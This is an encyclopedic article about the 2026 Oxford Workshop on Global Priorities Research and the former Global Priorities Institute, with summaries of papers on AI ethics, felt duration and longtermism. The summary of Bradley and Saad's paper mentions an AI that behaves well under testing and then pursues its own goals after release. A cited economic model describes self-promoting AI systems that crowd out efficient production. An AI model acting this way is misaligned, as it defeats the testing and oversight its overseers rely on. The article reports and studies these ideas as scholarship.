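# The 16th Oxford Workshop on Global Priorities Research, June 2026

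## The workshop series and the institute that ran it, 2019–2025

The 16th Oxford Workshop on Global Priorities Research was an academic philosophy meeting that Andreas Mogensen and Hilary Greaves, both of the University of Oxford, organised for 23 and 24 June 2026. It continued the numbering of a series that the Global Priorities Institute (GPI), an Oxford research institute, started in March 2019. GPI held the 15th workshop in December 2024 and closed at the end of July 2025, so the 16th was not a GPI event, although Greaves had been the institute's founding director and Mogensen one of its researchers.

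Global priorities research is academic work on how to use limited resources to do the most good. It draws mainly on philosophy and economics. A typical question is whether to fund global health programmes or work on existential risk, which is the risk of human extinction or of another permanent loss of most of the future's value. A global health programme will very probably do a fairly small amount of good. Work on existential risk will often achieve nothing, but the benefit is enormous if it succeeds. Lara Buchak, a philosopher who works on risk, took up this question in a 2019 lecture and asked whether the answer changes for someone who dislikes risk. The lecture's abstract appears in the University of Oxford's *The Parfit Memorial Lectures*.

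Much of GPI's work concerned longtermism, the view that effects on the very long-run future mainly determine which actions are best. The argument is that the future of sentient life could be vast, so most of what an action changes for better or worse may lie far in the future. GPI made longtermism its main research theme in its first full academic year, and used its workshop series page, *Oxford Workshops on Global Priorities Research*, to ask for arguments for and against it.

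### The institute

GPI became an institute within the university in January 2018, according to its November update (Global Priorities Institute, 2018). The University of Oxford's *Global Priorities Institute opens at Oxford* (2018) announced the opening publicly on 6 April and named the donors as Luke Ding, Shamil Chandaria and the Open Philanthropy Project, a grantmaking organisation. In another university news item, *New Global Priorities Institute opens*, Greaves described the hope of a world that routinely sets its priorities by evidence and reason, with "good" understood as impartially as possible.

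Greaves led GPI until 2022. The IAI speaker page *Hilary Greaves* dates the directorship from 2017, shortly before the institute formally existed. In April 2023 the economist Eva Vivalt, on leave from the University of Toronto, set out plans for the job in *Current plans as the incoming director of the Global Priorities Institute*. Vivalt wanted more empirical economics, since GPI's economists had so far worked mostly on theory. Vivalt also hoped to expand into psychology and to find out whether GPI's philosophers and economists had anything useful to add to the discussion of AI.

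Open Philanthropy paid for a large part of the institute and its workshops. The seed money was £2 million from Open Philanthropy and a promise of another £2 million from two private philanthropists, according to the *Global Priorities Institute* entry on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's discussion site. The institute reported £2.5 million in grants from Open Philanthropy and £3 million from other private donors by the end of the 2018–19 academic year.

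Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures, a foundation that works with it, published notices of six grants to GPI, totalling about $17.6 million. Open Philanthropy's *Global Priorities Institute* records the first, £2.4 million (then about $3.1 million) over five years from February 2018. Good Ventures' *Global Priorities Institute* records the second, $3.3 million in April 2020. Good Ventures listed another $3.3 million in June 2021 and $2.3 million in August 2022. Open Philanthropy added $2.5 million for operating costs in February 2023, and Good Ventures reported a final $3.1 million that October. The first three grants, about $9.7 million together, came before January 2022, by which time GPI had grown from a handful of philosophers to 15 full-time researchers.

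It is not clear why the Global Priorities Institute closed. Its farewell page, *History of GPI*, gives the date and a long list of publications but no reason, and the timing of the grants is not enough to infer one. The publication list has whole sections on the risks of artificial intelligence and on digital minds, meaning computer systems that have, or might have, experiences or interests of their own, so both subjects were already familiar to this circle of researchers when the 16th workshop covered them.

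### How the workshops worked

The Global Priorities Institute (GPI) wanted people outside Oxford to do global priorities research too, and the workshops were one of its main ways of finding them. Over two days, GPI staff and visitors presented work in progress. Speakers could give a conventional paper or spend ten minutes, or even three, on a very early idea. GPI also valued the conversations between sessions, where people could find collaborators.

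Attendance was mainly by invitation. For some editions GPI also took applications, which closed about eight weeks ahead for in-person meetings. Its published criteria required a genuine interest in the field, a background suited to the workshop's topics, and an academic track record. GPI sought a balance of disciplines, especially between philosophy and economics, and encouraged members of groups under-represented in those two subjects to apply. It also gave weight to seniority, especially at the smaller workshops, because it said the field already leaned heavily towards junior people. It still welcomed students.

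Economists were harder to attract than philosophers. Across the three online workshops of 2020–21, the Global Priorities Institute counted 118 philosophers and 61 economists from outside its staff. Twenty-five of the philosophers and 23 of the economists gave talks, so the economists who attended were nearly twice as likely as the philosophers to speak.

GPI said it held a larger workshop in June and a smaller one in December. According to the dates on its series page, it followed this schedule only in the later years.

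| Year | March | June or July | December |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 1st: 18–19 | 2nd: 1–2 July | 3rd: 12–13 |
| 2020 | 4th: 16–17 (cancelled) | none | 5th: 7–9 (online) |
| 2021 | 6th: 17–19 (online) | 7th: 23–25 June (online) | 8th: 6–8 (online) |
| 2022 | 9th: 20–21 | 10th: 27–28 June | 11th: 5–6 |
| 2023 | none | 12th: 19–20 June | 13th: 4–5 |
| 2024 | none | 14th: 13–14 June | 15th: 9–10 |

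The June 2022 workshop was almost certainly held in person, as the series list implies, although the Global Priorities Institute's notice for it, *10th Oxford Workshop on Global Priorities Research*, has the word "online" beside the date. The event app, which has the same title, included wifi details for the conference venue and directions for finding Covid tests in participants' hotel rooms.

In its farewell message, GPI said it had held 20 academic workshops but did not list them. It held 14 numbered editions, a separate workshop on the economics of catastrophe in 2018–19, and student workshops in 2022 and 2023, which makes 17. GPI may also have counted the second day of the 3rd workshop separately, since it was a one-day meeting on predicting and influencing the far future. That still leaves at least two workshops unaccounted for. The 2023 student workshop, the *Open Student Workshop on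 Global Priorities Research*, was for students from under-represented groups, who attended the 12th workshop as part of a four-day visit.

### Two programmes: July 2019 and June 2021

The agenda of the *2nd Oxford Workshop on Global Priorities Research* (2019) lists 30 titled talks and a session of speed talks. The Global Priorities Institute organised the workshop with the Forethought Foundation, a sister organisation that funded graduate students in the field.

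Some of the philosophy was very abstract. Hayden Wilkinson began from the fact that the physical world is chaotic, so nobody can foresee the long-run results of even a small act. In a finite world, an agent who cannot tell which of two acts will have the better outcome can still compare their expected values. But the future may contain infinitely many people, and then outcomes can no longer be ranked by their totals. Wilkinson found that the other methods philosophers have proposed for infinite cases leave chaotic outcomes incomparable. This is worse than uncertainty, because gambles over incomparable outcomes are incomparable too. Under those methods, there is no justification for longtermism or for any practical claim that one act is better than another. Wilkinson held that this conclusion can be avoided by giving up some cherished moral principles.

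Mogensen asked whether people may give less weight to later generations out of partiality, much as they favour their own relatives. Roger Crisp argued that there are reasons to think the extinction of sentient life on Earth would be good overall, so the organisers apparently did not require speakers to share the institute's outlook.

The economists' work was more quantitative. Standard models of the cost of climate change either ignore deaths or count them as lost output. When Danny Bressler added an explicit effect of warming on mortality to one of them, the DICE model, the welfare cost of climate change tripled. Many advocates for wild animals had come to believe that suffering outweighs enjoyment in nature because of a 1995 model by Yew-Kwang Ng. Zach Groff reported an error in that model, and the corrected version does not show which is greater. The psychologist Lucius Caviola presented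 five studies with a total of 2,507 participants. The participants did not regard human extinction as uniquely bad compared with a catastrophe that humanity barely survives, partly because they thought about the immediate deaths and not about the future that extinction would rule out.

AI was a minor topic in 2019. Olle Häggström discussed Steve Omohundro and Nick Bostrom's theory, which distinguishes an AI's final goals from the instrumental goals it adopts to achieve them. Häggström considered it practically the only serious attempt to predict a superintelligent machine's goals, but questioned its validity and scope. Lewis Ho examined when to start AI safety research, since starting early leaves more time but waiting brings more expertise. Ho also asked how much a policymaker would gain from a more precise forecast of AI progress. Maximilian Negele discussed moral status, the standing of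 a being whose interests count morally for its own sake, and urged the field to prepare for machine minds whose mental states humans might be unable to understand.

Two years later, the Global Priorities Institute held its *7th Oxford Workshop on Global Priorities Research* online, with up to five sessions in parallel. An earlier version of the workshop notice listed the hours as three to six in the afternoon and the application deadline as a month before the event. The economist Robert Pindyck gave the keynote on climate and other catastrophes. He argued that what matters about climate change is the chance of a catastrophic outcome, and that the usual models linking climate and the economy are no use for estimating it. Rough subjective estimates or a systematic survey of experts, he argued, might have to do instead.

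Maya Eden's talk was about the social discount rate, the rate at which a society marks down benefits that come later. She showed that the choice of rate, which most people treat as a question between generations, also has consequences for people of different ages alive now. If the social rate is 4.5 percentage points below the market interest rate, then on standard assumptions it is worth taking a dollar of consumption from a 70-year-old to give a 20-year-old ten cents. The reasoning can be reconstructed from compound interest. At the market rate, a 20-year-old would trade a dollar now for a much larger sum at 70. Society discounts that later sum less steeply, and over 50 years a gap of 4.5 points compounds to a factor of between nine and ten. Anyone who finds the transfer from old to young unacceptable has a reason to doubt either the low social rate or one of the assumptions.

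Matthias Doepke proposed a way to compare a larger population with a smaller one when some people exist only in the larger, an old difficulty in population ethics. He imagined a fixed stock of souls who each live many lives in turn. In a smaller population, souls wait longer between lives, and people can judge by introspection how bad a wait would be. Reincarnation is only a device for making the comparison, so the method doesn't require anyone to believe in it.

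Two of the philosophers challenged longtermism from within. David Thorstad accepted it for donors free to give to any cause, but argued that it often fails when the choice is confined to one cause area, or when the analysis allows for options the decision-maker has not thought of. Joe Roussos examined unawareness more generally. In the standard Bayesian theory of belief, agents learn by revising probabilities they already hold, so the theory cannot represent possibilities that have never occurred to them, and the distant future must contain many of these. Roussos advised longtermists to keep their doubts even where the formal theory appears to justify confidence.

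None of the talks on the first two days was about AI. Kian Mintz-Woo, who proposed adding estimated long-term costs to the prices of products, mentioned AI safety only as an area where the scheme might not work well.

By June 2024, the Global Priorities Institute (GPI) had changed its description of the workshop. In the notice for the *14th Oxford Workshop on Global Priorities Research*, GPI listed psychology alongside philosophy and economics and promised "various topics" from the research agenda, whereas the earlier notices had put longtermism first.

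### June 2025

There were two public lectures in GPI's last summer. On 16 June the Princeton philosopher Jacob Nebel gave the Parfit Memorial Lecture at Pembroke College, according to the Global Priorities Institute's *Parfit Memorial Lecture 2025* (2025). He discussed the Procreation Asymmetry, the view that it is wrong to create people who will have bad lives but nobody is obliged to create people who will have good ones. Nebel began with Derek Parfit's observation that most people believe both halves, according to *2025 Parfit Memorial Lecture*, an account by the Oxford doctoral student Heller (2025). In the abstract, published in the Uehiro Oxford Institute's *The 2025 Parfit Memorial Lecture*, Nebel argued that the Asymmetry conflicts with plausible principles about what is permitted and what is required. Many of its defenders hold that adding a happy person to the world is neutral.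 Nebel's solution keeps the Asymmetry but allows that adding happy people is good, and uses that goodness to resolve these conflicts.

Two days later the economist Jeffrey Ely, of Northwestern University, gave the Atkinson Memorial Lecture, part of a joint series of GPI and the economics department, according to the University of Oxford's *Atkinson Memorial Lecture 2025*. The abstract, in OxTalks' *Atkinson Memorial Lecture 2025*, sets out a model in which profit-seeking firms use AI to automate production, including the production of more AI. The machines then undergo something like natural selection, in which those that steer production towards making more machines can crowd out those that serve efficient production, even though every firm is only after profit. Ely asked whether competition would correct this. In the model, if AI systems are less than perfectly transparent, the self-promoting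 machines upset every efficient arrangement, and the only stable outcome of competition leaves consumption at catastrophic levels.

There is no record of a numbered workshop in June 2025, although one had followed the Parfit lecture within eleven days in each of the four previous years. It is uncertain whether the Global Priorities Institute (GPI) planned one for 2025. Its series page, updated at some point after the December 2024 workshop, lists no later edition, past or planned. The latest workshop talk among its recordings is Fryxell's *Infinite Ignorance*, from December 2024. GPI may have discussed a 16th edition internally and dropped it as the closure approached. The next numbered workshop on record is *The 16th Oxford Workshop on Global Priorities Research*, which PhilEvents lists for June 2026.

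## The 16th workshop, 23–24 June 2026

Almost everything public about the 16th workshop comes from one entry on PhilEvents, a website where philosophers advertise conferences. Mogensen and Greaves planned to hold it at the University of Oxford's Stephen A. Schwarzman Centre for the Humanities. The workshop was due to start at 10 a.m. on Tuesday 23 June and end at 5 p.m. the next day, according to the entry's calendar file.

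To attend, people had to submit a short application form by 17 May. The organisers aimed to tell all applicants by 22 May whether there was still space, so they had probably already promised many places. They invited applications to attend but not papers, which suggests that they chose the speakers themselves.

The organisers gave three examples of subjects for the talks. The first was the potential for transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society at least as much as the industrial revolution did, and the ethical problems likely to come with it. The others were how to weigh the effects of our actions on "different kinds of minds", and how effects on the long-term future bear on decisions made now. Talks could also cover other philosophical questions about which of the world's problems are most pressing and what to do about them.

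The workshop probably went ahead, but no public source confirms it. About two weeks beforehand, the PhilEvents entry had a long list of speakers and no sign of a cancellation. The Oxford Faculty of Philosophy's *Digest Summer Vacation 2026* (2026), which covers philosophy events in Oxford over that summer, does not list the workshop. It does list another workshop at the Schwarzman Centre on 24 June, an afternoon of social philosophy that James Laing convened. The omission is only weak evidence that the meeting did not take place, because the faculty asks people to send in entries and the organisers had little reason to advertise a meeting whose application deadline had passed.

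### The speakers

A copy of the PhilEvents entry from early June lists 23 speakers by institution but not by name. There is no public programme, and no public source links a particular talk to the workshop.

The 23 speakers came from 16 institutions. Twelve worked in Britain, five of them at Oxford, three at the London School of Economics, and one each at Bristol, Nottingham, Imperial College London and Birkbeck. Four worked elsewhere in Europe, two at LMU Munich and one each at Bochum and Stockholm. Three came from American universities, one each from the University of Texas at Austin, Vanderbilt and Florida Atlantic University. The other four came from the Okanagan campus of the University of British Columbia, Lingnan University in Hong Kong, the University of Western Australia and Eleos AI Research.

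Eleos, the only institution on the list that is not a university, studies the welfare of AI systems, including whether they have interests that count morally. Its presence makes it likely that the "different kinds of minds" included digital minds as well as animals, which the call left open. The other affiliations are much weaker evidence of what the talks covered. Imperial is best known for science and engineering, but a speaker from there could easily have given a talk on ethics. It is also unclear whether Mogensen and Greaves were among the five speakers from Oxford.

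The workshop had 23 talks over two days. If both days ran from ten to five without a lunch break, each speaker would have had about 36 minutes. The organisers must have kept the talks short, put several speakers on panels or run sessions in parallel. GPI did all three in June 2023, when up to three talks began at the same time and some speakers had 20 minutes.

The size of the audience is unknown. Two people, one from Nottingham and one from the London School of Economics, marked themselves as attending on PhilEvents, but this did not register them for the workshop.

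### The calls of 2023, 2024 and 2026

GPI had also advertised its June workshops of 2023 and 2024 on the same website, PhilEvents. The 2023 notice is titled *12th Oxford Workshop on Global Priorities Research*, and the 2024 notice is a call for the 14th workshop.

| | June 2023 (12th) | June 2024 (14th) | June 2026 (16th) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host | GPI | GPI | University of Oxford |
| Venue | Keble College | St Anne's College | Schwarzman Centre |
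| Disciplines | Philosophy and economics, "among other fields" | Philosophy, economics and psychology, "among other fields" | Philosophy |
| Topics | Longtermism; general issues in cause prioritisation | Topics from GPI's research agenda | Transformative AI; different kinds of minds; long-term effects |
| Application deadline | 19 March, 13 weeks ahead | 1 April, 10 weeks ahead | 17 May, 5 weeks ahead |
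| Cost | Free, with limited help for travel and accommodation | Free, with possible financial help | Not mentioned |

In 2023, GPI asked for talks on longtermism and on cause prioritisation, the choice of which problems to work on. Its examples for cause prioritisation were decision theory, epistemology, game theory and the theory of optimal stopping, which deals with when to stop waiting or searching and act. A year later, it referred applicants to its research agenda instead.

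Mogensen and Greaves could not refer to the agenda of a working institute. They also dropped the question with which the Global Priorities Institute (GPI) had opened both earlier calls, about how to do the most good with limited resources. They described the subject as identifying, prioritising among and addressing the world's most pressing problems. This is very close to GPI's farewell message, which described global priorities research as a field that tries to identify, understand and address such problems. The new wording is therefore not evidence that the organisers had a new conception of the field.

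The 2026 call covers longtermism without using the word, which GPI had already left out in 2024. In 2023, GPI had presented longtermism as a specific claim to debate. The 2026 organisers instead asked how long-term effects bear on present decisions, a question that people who think those effects hardly matter could answer as readily as longtermists.

Only the 2026 call mentions AI, which it lists first. This is some evidence that the organisers thought AI important, but the list may not be in order of importance, and the call doesn't show how many talks were on each subject. The narrowing to philosophy is a clearer change, after GPI's long efforts to attract economists. Mogensen and Greaves are both philosophers, and after the institute closed they may have lacked both the contacts and the money to organise a meeting across three disciplines.

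### How much a call reveals

A workshop could cover topics that its call had not mentioned. The Global Priorities Institute (GPI) did not mention AI, animals or psychology in its call for the June 2023 workshop, but all three were on the programme, which survives in GPI's *12th Oxford Workshop on Global Priorities Research*.

Three of the 13 talks on the first day were about AI. Vincent Conitzer wanted to get advanced AI agents to cooperate by extending game theory to them, since they differ in some ways from the agents game theorists usually study. Maximilian Kasy started from the premise that an AI system maximises a single measurable objective. People have different objectives, so any such system will produce winners and losers, and somebody has to decide how to trade off their interests. Kasy concluded that the algorithms, the data and the computing infrastructure should be under democratic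 control. Wim Naudé considered the existential risks of AI, including those from an AI built by extraterrestrials, and concluded that humanity should speed up AI development as a precaution.

The 2023 meeting also covered different kinds of minds. On the first morning, the leaders of the Wild Animal Welfare Program and the Mind, Ethics, and Policy Program introduced their groups, and the day ended with a panel on animal welfare. On the second day, Mogensen spoke about how long an experience feels, since a minute of pain can seem longer or shorter than a minute. He argued that no known account of felt duration makes it plausible that the felt length of a pain determines how bad it is for the person who has it, though the idea is a natural one. On some plausible accounts, he argued, felt duration is irrelevant in itself. The question would matter a good deal for comparing humans with animals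 or machines whose experience runs at a different speed.

The workshop also covered longtermism, as the call had promised, and some speakers approached it through an unexpected topic, falling birth rates, which was the subject of a four-talk symposium on the first day. Sangita Vyas presented population projections that, unlike most, continue well past 2100. In one group of scenarios fertility stays below replacement, the level at which each generation is as large as the last, and in another it recovers. The size of any stable long-run population would depend on when the recovery began. Without a recovery, the world's population would exceed two billion for only about 400 years in total, and four-fifths of all human births, past and future, would already have happened.

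Michael Geruso argued that there is no good reason to expect birth rates to recover on their own, and that governments have had little success in raising them, whether through modest support for parents or through coercion. Kevin Kuruc thought the usual arguments about climate and innovation are wrong about how a smaller population would affect welfare. He thought the likely harms were different ones, including the loss of the advantages people get from living and working close together. Dean Spears connected the subject to longtermism, since a small population might die out from a threat that a larger one would survive.

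Other speakers dealt with the evidence and reasoning behind longtermism. Ina Jäntgen distinguished three ways an action's effects can persist, and argued that the methods scientists commonly use to study long-run effects are badly suited to showing that effects persist. Jacob Barrett defended ignoring tiny probabilities of enormous benefits, although the threshold for ignoring them would have to be vague.

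Much of the second morning was about psychology. Matthew Coleman reported that people put the chance of human extinction this century at 5%, but thought it would have to be 30% before preventing it should be society's top priority. American and Chinese participants gave similar answers, and teaching them about expected value did little to change their priorities. Valentina Bosetti and colleagues ran an online experiment with 1,378 people on a shared resource that passes from one generation to the next. When they asked participants to forecast what later generations would do, the contribution rate rose from 46% to over 60%.

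Carter Allen and Johanna Salu described an experiment on decisions that any one member of a group can impose on everybody, such as leaking a dangerous scientific finding. A person's choice to go ahead makes a difference only if nobody else would have done the same. If the result is good, somebody else will probably bring it about anyway, so the choice is more likely to make a difference when the result is bad. Participants overlooked this reason for holding back.

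Greaves's own talk was about whether a bystander has any reason to stop someone from breaking a moral constraint, apart from the harm it would prevent. Moral constraints are rules, such as the one against killing, that many philosophers believe hold even when breaking them would do more good. Greaves expected bystanders to have hardly any such reason, in which case there would also be little moral reason to fight injustice beyond preventing the harm it does.

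All three subjects of the 2026 call were therefore on the programme three years earlier, though GPI had advertised only one of them. Mogensen and Greaves may have given AI and other minds more time than GPI had, or the new call may just have described more fully what the workshops had long covered. The restriction to philosophy probably made more difference. A meeting on philosophical questions has plenty of room for Mogensen on felt duration or Barrett on tiny probabilities, but less for population projections and experiments with a thousand participants, unless a philosopher brings them in as evidence.

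### Host, funding and a 17th workshop

PhilEvents lists the University of Oxford as the host of the 16th workshop but does not specify a faculty or institute. No public source names a funder. The PhilEvents entry mentions neither fees nor help with travel, though the organisers may have addressed both in the application form.

The organisers' only visible links to the Global Priorities Institute (GPI) are their own careers there and the number in the workshop's title. GPI's archive page has a form for people who want emails about future research that continues the institute's mission. On 25 June 2026, the day after the workshop was due to end, the page still did not mention it, though subscribers may have heard about it by email.

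No public source announces a 17th workshop. On GPI's old timetable, it would have been due in December 2026.

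## Three questions named in the call for participants

Each of the three subjects in the call has its own literature, much of it by people who worked at GPI or spoke at its workshops. The four papers below illustrate the questions, but there is no evidence that anyone presented them at the 16th workshop.

### Making AI safe and treating it well

The best-known worry about transformative AI is that powerful systems will pursue goals that conflict with human ones. Alignment is the work of giving them goals compatible with ours. In *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, Bradley and Saad (2025) argue that if such systems have moral status, aligning them could easily wrong them.

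Since nobody can be sure which computer systems have interests that count morally, Bradley and Saad say a system merits moral consideration if, on the evidence, there is a non-negligible probability that it has moral status. A digital mind would often meet that condition.

In Bradley and Saad's main example, a fictional company called OpenMind builds Emma, a whole-brain emulation, in 2080. Emma is a program that reproduces the causal structure of a human brain, and the science of the day strongly suggests that a perfect emulation would be conscious. OpenMind tests and adjusts Emma until she is safe and useful. Bradley and Saad find ten wrongs in this process, three of which (deception, brainwashing and destruction) are especially hard to separate from alignment.

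OpenMind deceives Emma because an emulation that knew it was being tested could behave well until its release and pursue its own goals afterwards. To learn how she would act outside, the company has to make her believe she is already there. It stages escapes and gives her false opportunities to copy herself or kill her enemies. OpenMind has to keep Emma wrong about nearly everything in her life for as long as the testing lasts, mostly for the benefit of others, which may be harder to excuse than a single lie.

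OpenMind uses what it learns from the tests to brainwash Emma. When she starts to think it would be wrong for humans to dominate AI systems, OpenMind deletes the belief. It also makes her feel stress or fear when she has unwanted thoughts, until she stops having them, and it adjusts her so that the resulting values feel like her own.

OpenMind also deletes many copies of Emma outright. Self-defence is a weak justification, because many of the copies were too confused to threaten anyone, and the later ones were dangerous only because OpenMind had chosen to build them. Keeping backups would not solve the problem, since the company would then have created even more beings whose fate it had to decide.

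The other seven wrongs are creating Emma for such a purpose, making her suffer, watching her constantly, exploiting her labour, confining her, limiting her abilities and denying her any political say. Bradley and Saad think the argument holds even if there is only a 1% chance that Emma has interests comparable to a human's, because airlines may not impose risks anywhere near that high on passengers. They extend the argument to Antony, an imagined successor of today's AI models that shows several features scientists associate with consciousness.

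Bradley and Saad argue that compensating Emma with large amounts of pleasure would not justify OpenMind's treatment of her. They use an example from the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, in which supporting a colleague's pay rise does not entitle you to punch her in the nose. Happiness in a later copy also cannot make up for what happened to a deleted one.

A better reply is to give Emma values that lead her to endorse her treatment. Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza imagined Sun Probe, a conscious spacecraft that wants above all to dive into the Sun and gather data, and does so with joy. If launching Sun Probe is permissible, aligning an Emma who wholeheartedly wants to be aligned may be too. Bradley and Saad reply that nobody could build Emma to have these values from her first moment, as Sun Probe does. She would acquire them through the training in dispute, so any consent she gave would come too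 late and would be a product of deception and manipulation. They also doubt that Sun Probe is treated acceptably, because its makers gave it no real opportunity to reflect on its values and change them.

This answer works well for an emulation, which is plausibly conscious long before it is aligned. It is weaker for a system that acquires interests only late in training, when its values are largely fixed, because before then there would have been no subject to manipulate. Whether AI systems could develop in that order depends on facts about consciousness and interests that ethics alone cannot settle.

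OpenMind could also say that if it slows down, a less scrupulous rival will win the race. Bradley and Saad point out that if every company reasons this way, they create the race they fear. Bradley and Saad concede, though, that the ethics of such races is difficult. They conclude that there is a strong presumption against creating and aligning such systems until someone has met the challenges, but they do not claim that ethical alignment is impossible. They tentatively suggest a moratorium or, failing that, measures such as a tax that rises with both a system's signs of moral status and how badly its users would be treating it if it had that status.

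Part of their case depends on how to measure time. One stage of Emma's training takes just under two years by the clock but about ten million years as she experiences it. If only clock time matters, she suffers far less at that stage than it first appears, although the deception and the deletions are no less wrong.

### Pain in fast minds

Suppose a digital mind runs 1,000 times faster than a human brain and is about to be in pain for one minute. If its experience speeds up in proportion, that minute might feel like 16 hours and 40 minutes. A human is about to suffer equally intense pain for ten hours, and a rescuer can prevent only one of the two pains. The digital mind's pain would feel longer, but the human's would last 600 times as long by the clock.

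In *Welfare and Felt Duration*, published in *Noûs* in November 2025, Mogensen develops the argument from his June 2023 workshop talk that pain should not be measured by how long it feels. The view he opposes is tempting because it seems we should judge how well a life goes from the point of view of the person living it. He tests this view by considering pains that have the same intensity and clock duration but differ in how long they feel.

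Mogensen first separates felt duration from beliefs about duration. Someone in pain for six minutes who believes it lasted five is no better off for the mistake. If felt duration matters, it must be because of something in the experience itself, so he examines two theories of what that might be.

According to one theory, time seems slow when thoughts speed up relative to outside events. This fits reports from people in mortal danger. A student whose steering failed at 60 miles an hour said the car seemed to take five minutes to stop, though it took a few seconds. But it is hard to see why a pain should be worse just because the sufferer's other thoughts are moving faster. Racing thoughts may make a pain more intense, for instance by drawing attention to it, but that is a separate effect from making it seem longer.

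The other theory is that experience comes in separate frames, like a film. Some evidence for this is that people watching a spinning disc in steady light sometimes see it turn backwards, as wheels do on film. In the philosopher Carla Merino-Rajme's version, each frame feels like one unit of time, so a mind with more frames per minute experiences more subjective time. This could apply to animals as well as computers. Humans stop seeing a light flicker at about 60 flashes a second, while the pied flycatcher, a small bird, can still see flicker at more than twice that rate.

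Mogensen argues that the number of frames cannot be the basic measure of how bad a pain is, because a mind whose experience is continuous seems possible. If an unbroken stretch of experience counts as one frame, eight hours of pain would be no worse for such a mind than one second. So if more frames make pain worse, it must be for some other reason, and he considers two. First, a mind with more frames might notice brief peaks of pain that a slower mind averages out, but this would make no difference if the pain were perfectly steady. Second, there might be unnoticed gaps of unconsciousness between frames, so that a mind with more frames per minute spends more of each minute in pain.

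On the second of these accounts, the pain is worse because it takes up more clock time, so felt duration still does not matter in itself. The account also limits how much difference speed can make. If each moment of pain lasts *x* milliseconds and each gap lasts *y*, closing the gaps multiplies the pain by at most 1 + *y*/*x*. For the pain to become 1,000 times worse, ordinary human consciousness would have to be absent 99.9% of the time. One could avoid this limit by supposing that the moments of pain have no length. They could then only be counted, and twice as many would plausibly be twice as bad.

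A more powerful objection starts from a thought experiment. Tiny probes record everything in the nervous system of a woman called Simone from birth to death. Computers later replay her whole life, some in under an hour and others over decades. If the replays are conscious, each copy has the same experiences in the same order, and none can tell how fast it is running. It seems obvious that no copy's life feels better or worse than another's. If so, clock time cannot be what counts.

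Mogensen replies that we can't call two lives indistinguishable from the inside without first deciding which moments to compare. If we match moments by clock time, the lives differ, because the fast copy is already old when the slow one is an infant. Matching them by felt time assumes the point at issue. Allowing any one-to-one matching fails too. If a mind with almost no memory feels a constant pain for one second in one case and two seconds in another, every moment of the shorter pain can be paired with an identical moment of the longer one, but the longer pain is surely worse.

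A defender of felt duration could accept this example and still treat Simone's copies alike. In a mind running at a fixed speed, the two-second pain involves twice as much processing as the one-second pain, while all of Simone's copies go through the same processing. Mogensen considers the related argument that identical computations must produce identical welfare. He answers that abstract models of computation leave out time, which is a known weakness when they are applied to real minds. That answer shows that the models are incomplete, but it doesn't show that the clock time they leave out matters for welfare.

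A copy of Simone that lived through 80 years at 1,000 times normal speed would finish in about 29 days. Mogensen's position also has the strange consequence that, measured by clock time, all the copy's joys and pains together would count for a thousandth as much as hers. Many people will find it easier to believe that philosophers haven't yet worked out what felt duration is. Mogensen claims that defenders of felt duration now need a theory that vindicates it, but he doesn't claim to have proved that no theory could.

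### The long-term future and present decisions

Some estimates of future populations are so large partly because they include possible digital minds, but the case for longtermism does not depend on digital minds. In *The case for strong longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) argue that in the most important decisions, the options that are close to best overall are also close to best for the far future, and do much more good in the far future than in the near future. They take the far future to begin roughly a century from now.

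They argue by comparing costs. Bednets against malaria save a life for about $4,000, or 0.025 lives per $100, which they treat as a rough ceiling on the good that money can do in the near future. Their main estimate of the expected number of future beings is 10²⁴. They also use a low estimate of 10¹⁸ and a restricted one of 10¹⁴, which excludes digital minds and settlement in space. The table shows the expected number of future lives gained per $100 spent on reducing each of three risks.

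| Spending on | 10²⁴ future beings | 10¹⁸ | 10¹⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting the remaining large asteroids | 300,000 | 0.3 | 0.00003 |
| Preventing extreme pandemics | 200 million | 200 | 0.02 |
| AI safety and policy | 1 trillion | 1 million | 100 |

Only AI work does better than bednets on all three estimates. Greaves and MacAskill assume a 0.1% chance of an AI catastrophe this century and suppose that $1 billion of well-targeted spending would prevent 1% of such catastrophes, which lowers the risk by one in 100,000. Each $100 then lowers it by one in a trillion, which saves an expected 100 lives if 10¹⁴ are at stake.

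They admit that these inputs are judgements. With 10¹⁴ future beings, a 0.001% risk and a 0.001% chance of preventing the catastrophe, the result would be only 0.001 lives per $100, well below the figure for bednets. They consider that combination unreasonable.

They also answer the worry that any effect we have now will fade long before the far future. Some states of the world last a very long time once they begin, such as extinction, or rule by an AI or by a dictator who hands power to an AI. An action that makes such a state less likely can matter for as long as the state would have lasted. Even people who see no loss in the absence of future generations could value preventing bad AI rule, because a large population would exist whether or not it was prevented.

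David Thorstad, who spoke at the June 2021 workshop, questions the size of the stakes. In *High risk, low reward*, he notes that people who think reducing existential risk has astronomical value often also think the risk is very high, perhaps 20% this century. He argues that the second belief undermines the first, although one would expect the opposite.

His simplest model assumes that every century humanity survives has the same value *v* and that the risk of extinction is *r* in every century. The expected value of the future is then

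*v*(1 − *r*) + *v*(1 − *r*)² + *v*(1 − *r*)³ + … = *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*.

With *r* = 0.2, this is only 4*v*, because humanity is unlikely to last long. Now suppose that somebody cuts this century's risk by a fraction *f*, from *r* to (1 − *f*)*r*, and leaves later risks unchanged. The chance of surviving the century rises by *fr*. Survival is worth *v* for this century plus *v*(1 − *r*)/*r* for the later ones, which comes to *v*/*r*. The gain is therefore

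*fr* × *v*/*r* = *fv*.

The level of risk cancels out because a higher risk means more risk to remove but less future to save. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 0.1*v*, a tenth of the value of a century, and even eliminating it is worth only the value of one century.

The result changes completely if the danger is temporary. Suppose risk is *r* this century and *s* in every later one. Survival is then worth *v* + *v*(1 − *s*)/*s*, or *v*/*s*, and the gain is

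*fr* × *v*/*s* = *frv*/*s*.

With *f* = 0.1 and *r* = 0.2, the chance of survival rises by two percentage points. With *s* = 0.0001, survival is worth 10,000*v*, so the gain is 200*v*, 2,000 times the gain under constant risk.

This is the one-century case of Thorstad's general formula, which allows the dangerous period to last longer. The gain falls to 160*v* if the period lasts two centuries, about 27*v* if it lasts ten, and about 0.1*v* if it lasts fifty. He compares two people who face a 20% chance of death each day, one for a weekend and the other for a year. It makes sense for the first to spend heavily on surviving today, but the second will almost certainly die anyway and would do better to enjoy the time left. A large gain also requires the later risk to be very low. If it fell only to 1% per century, the 200*v* would shrink to 2*v*.

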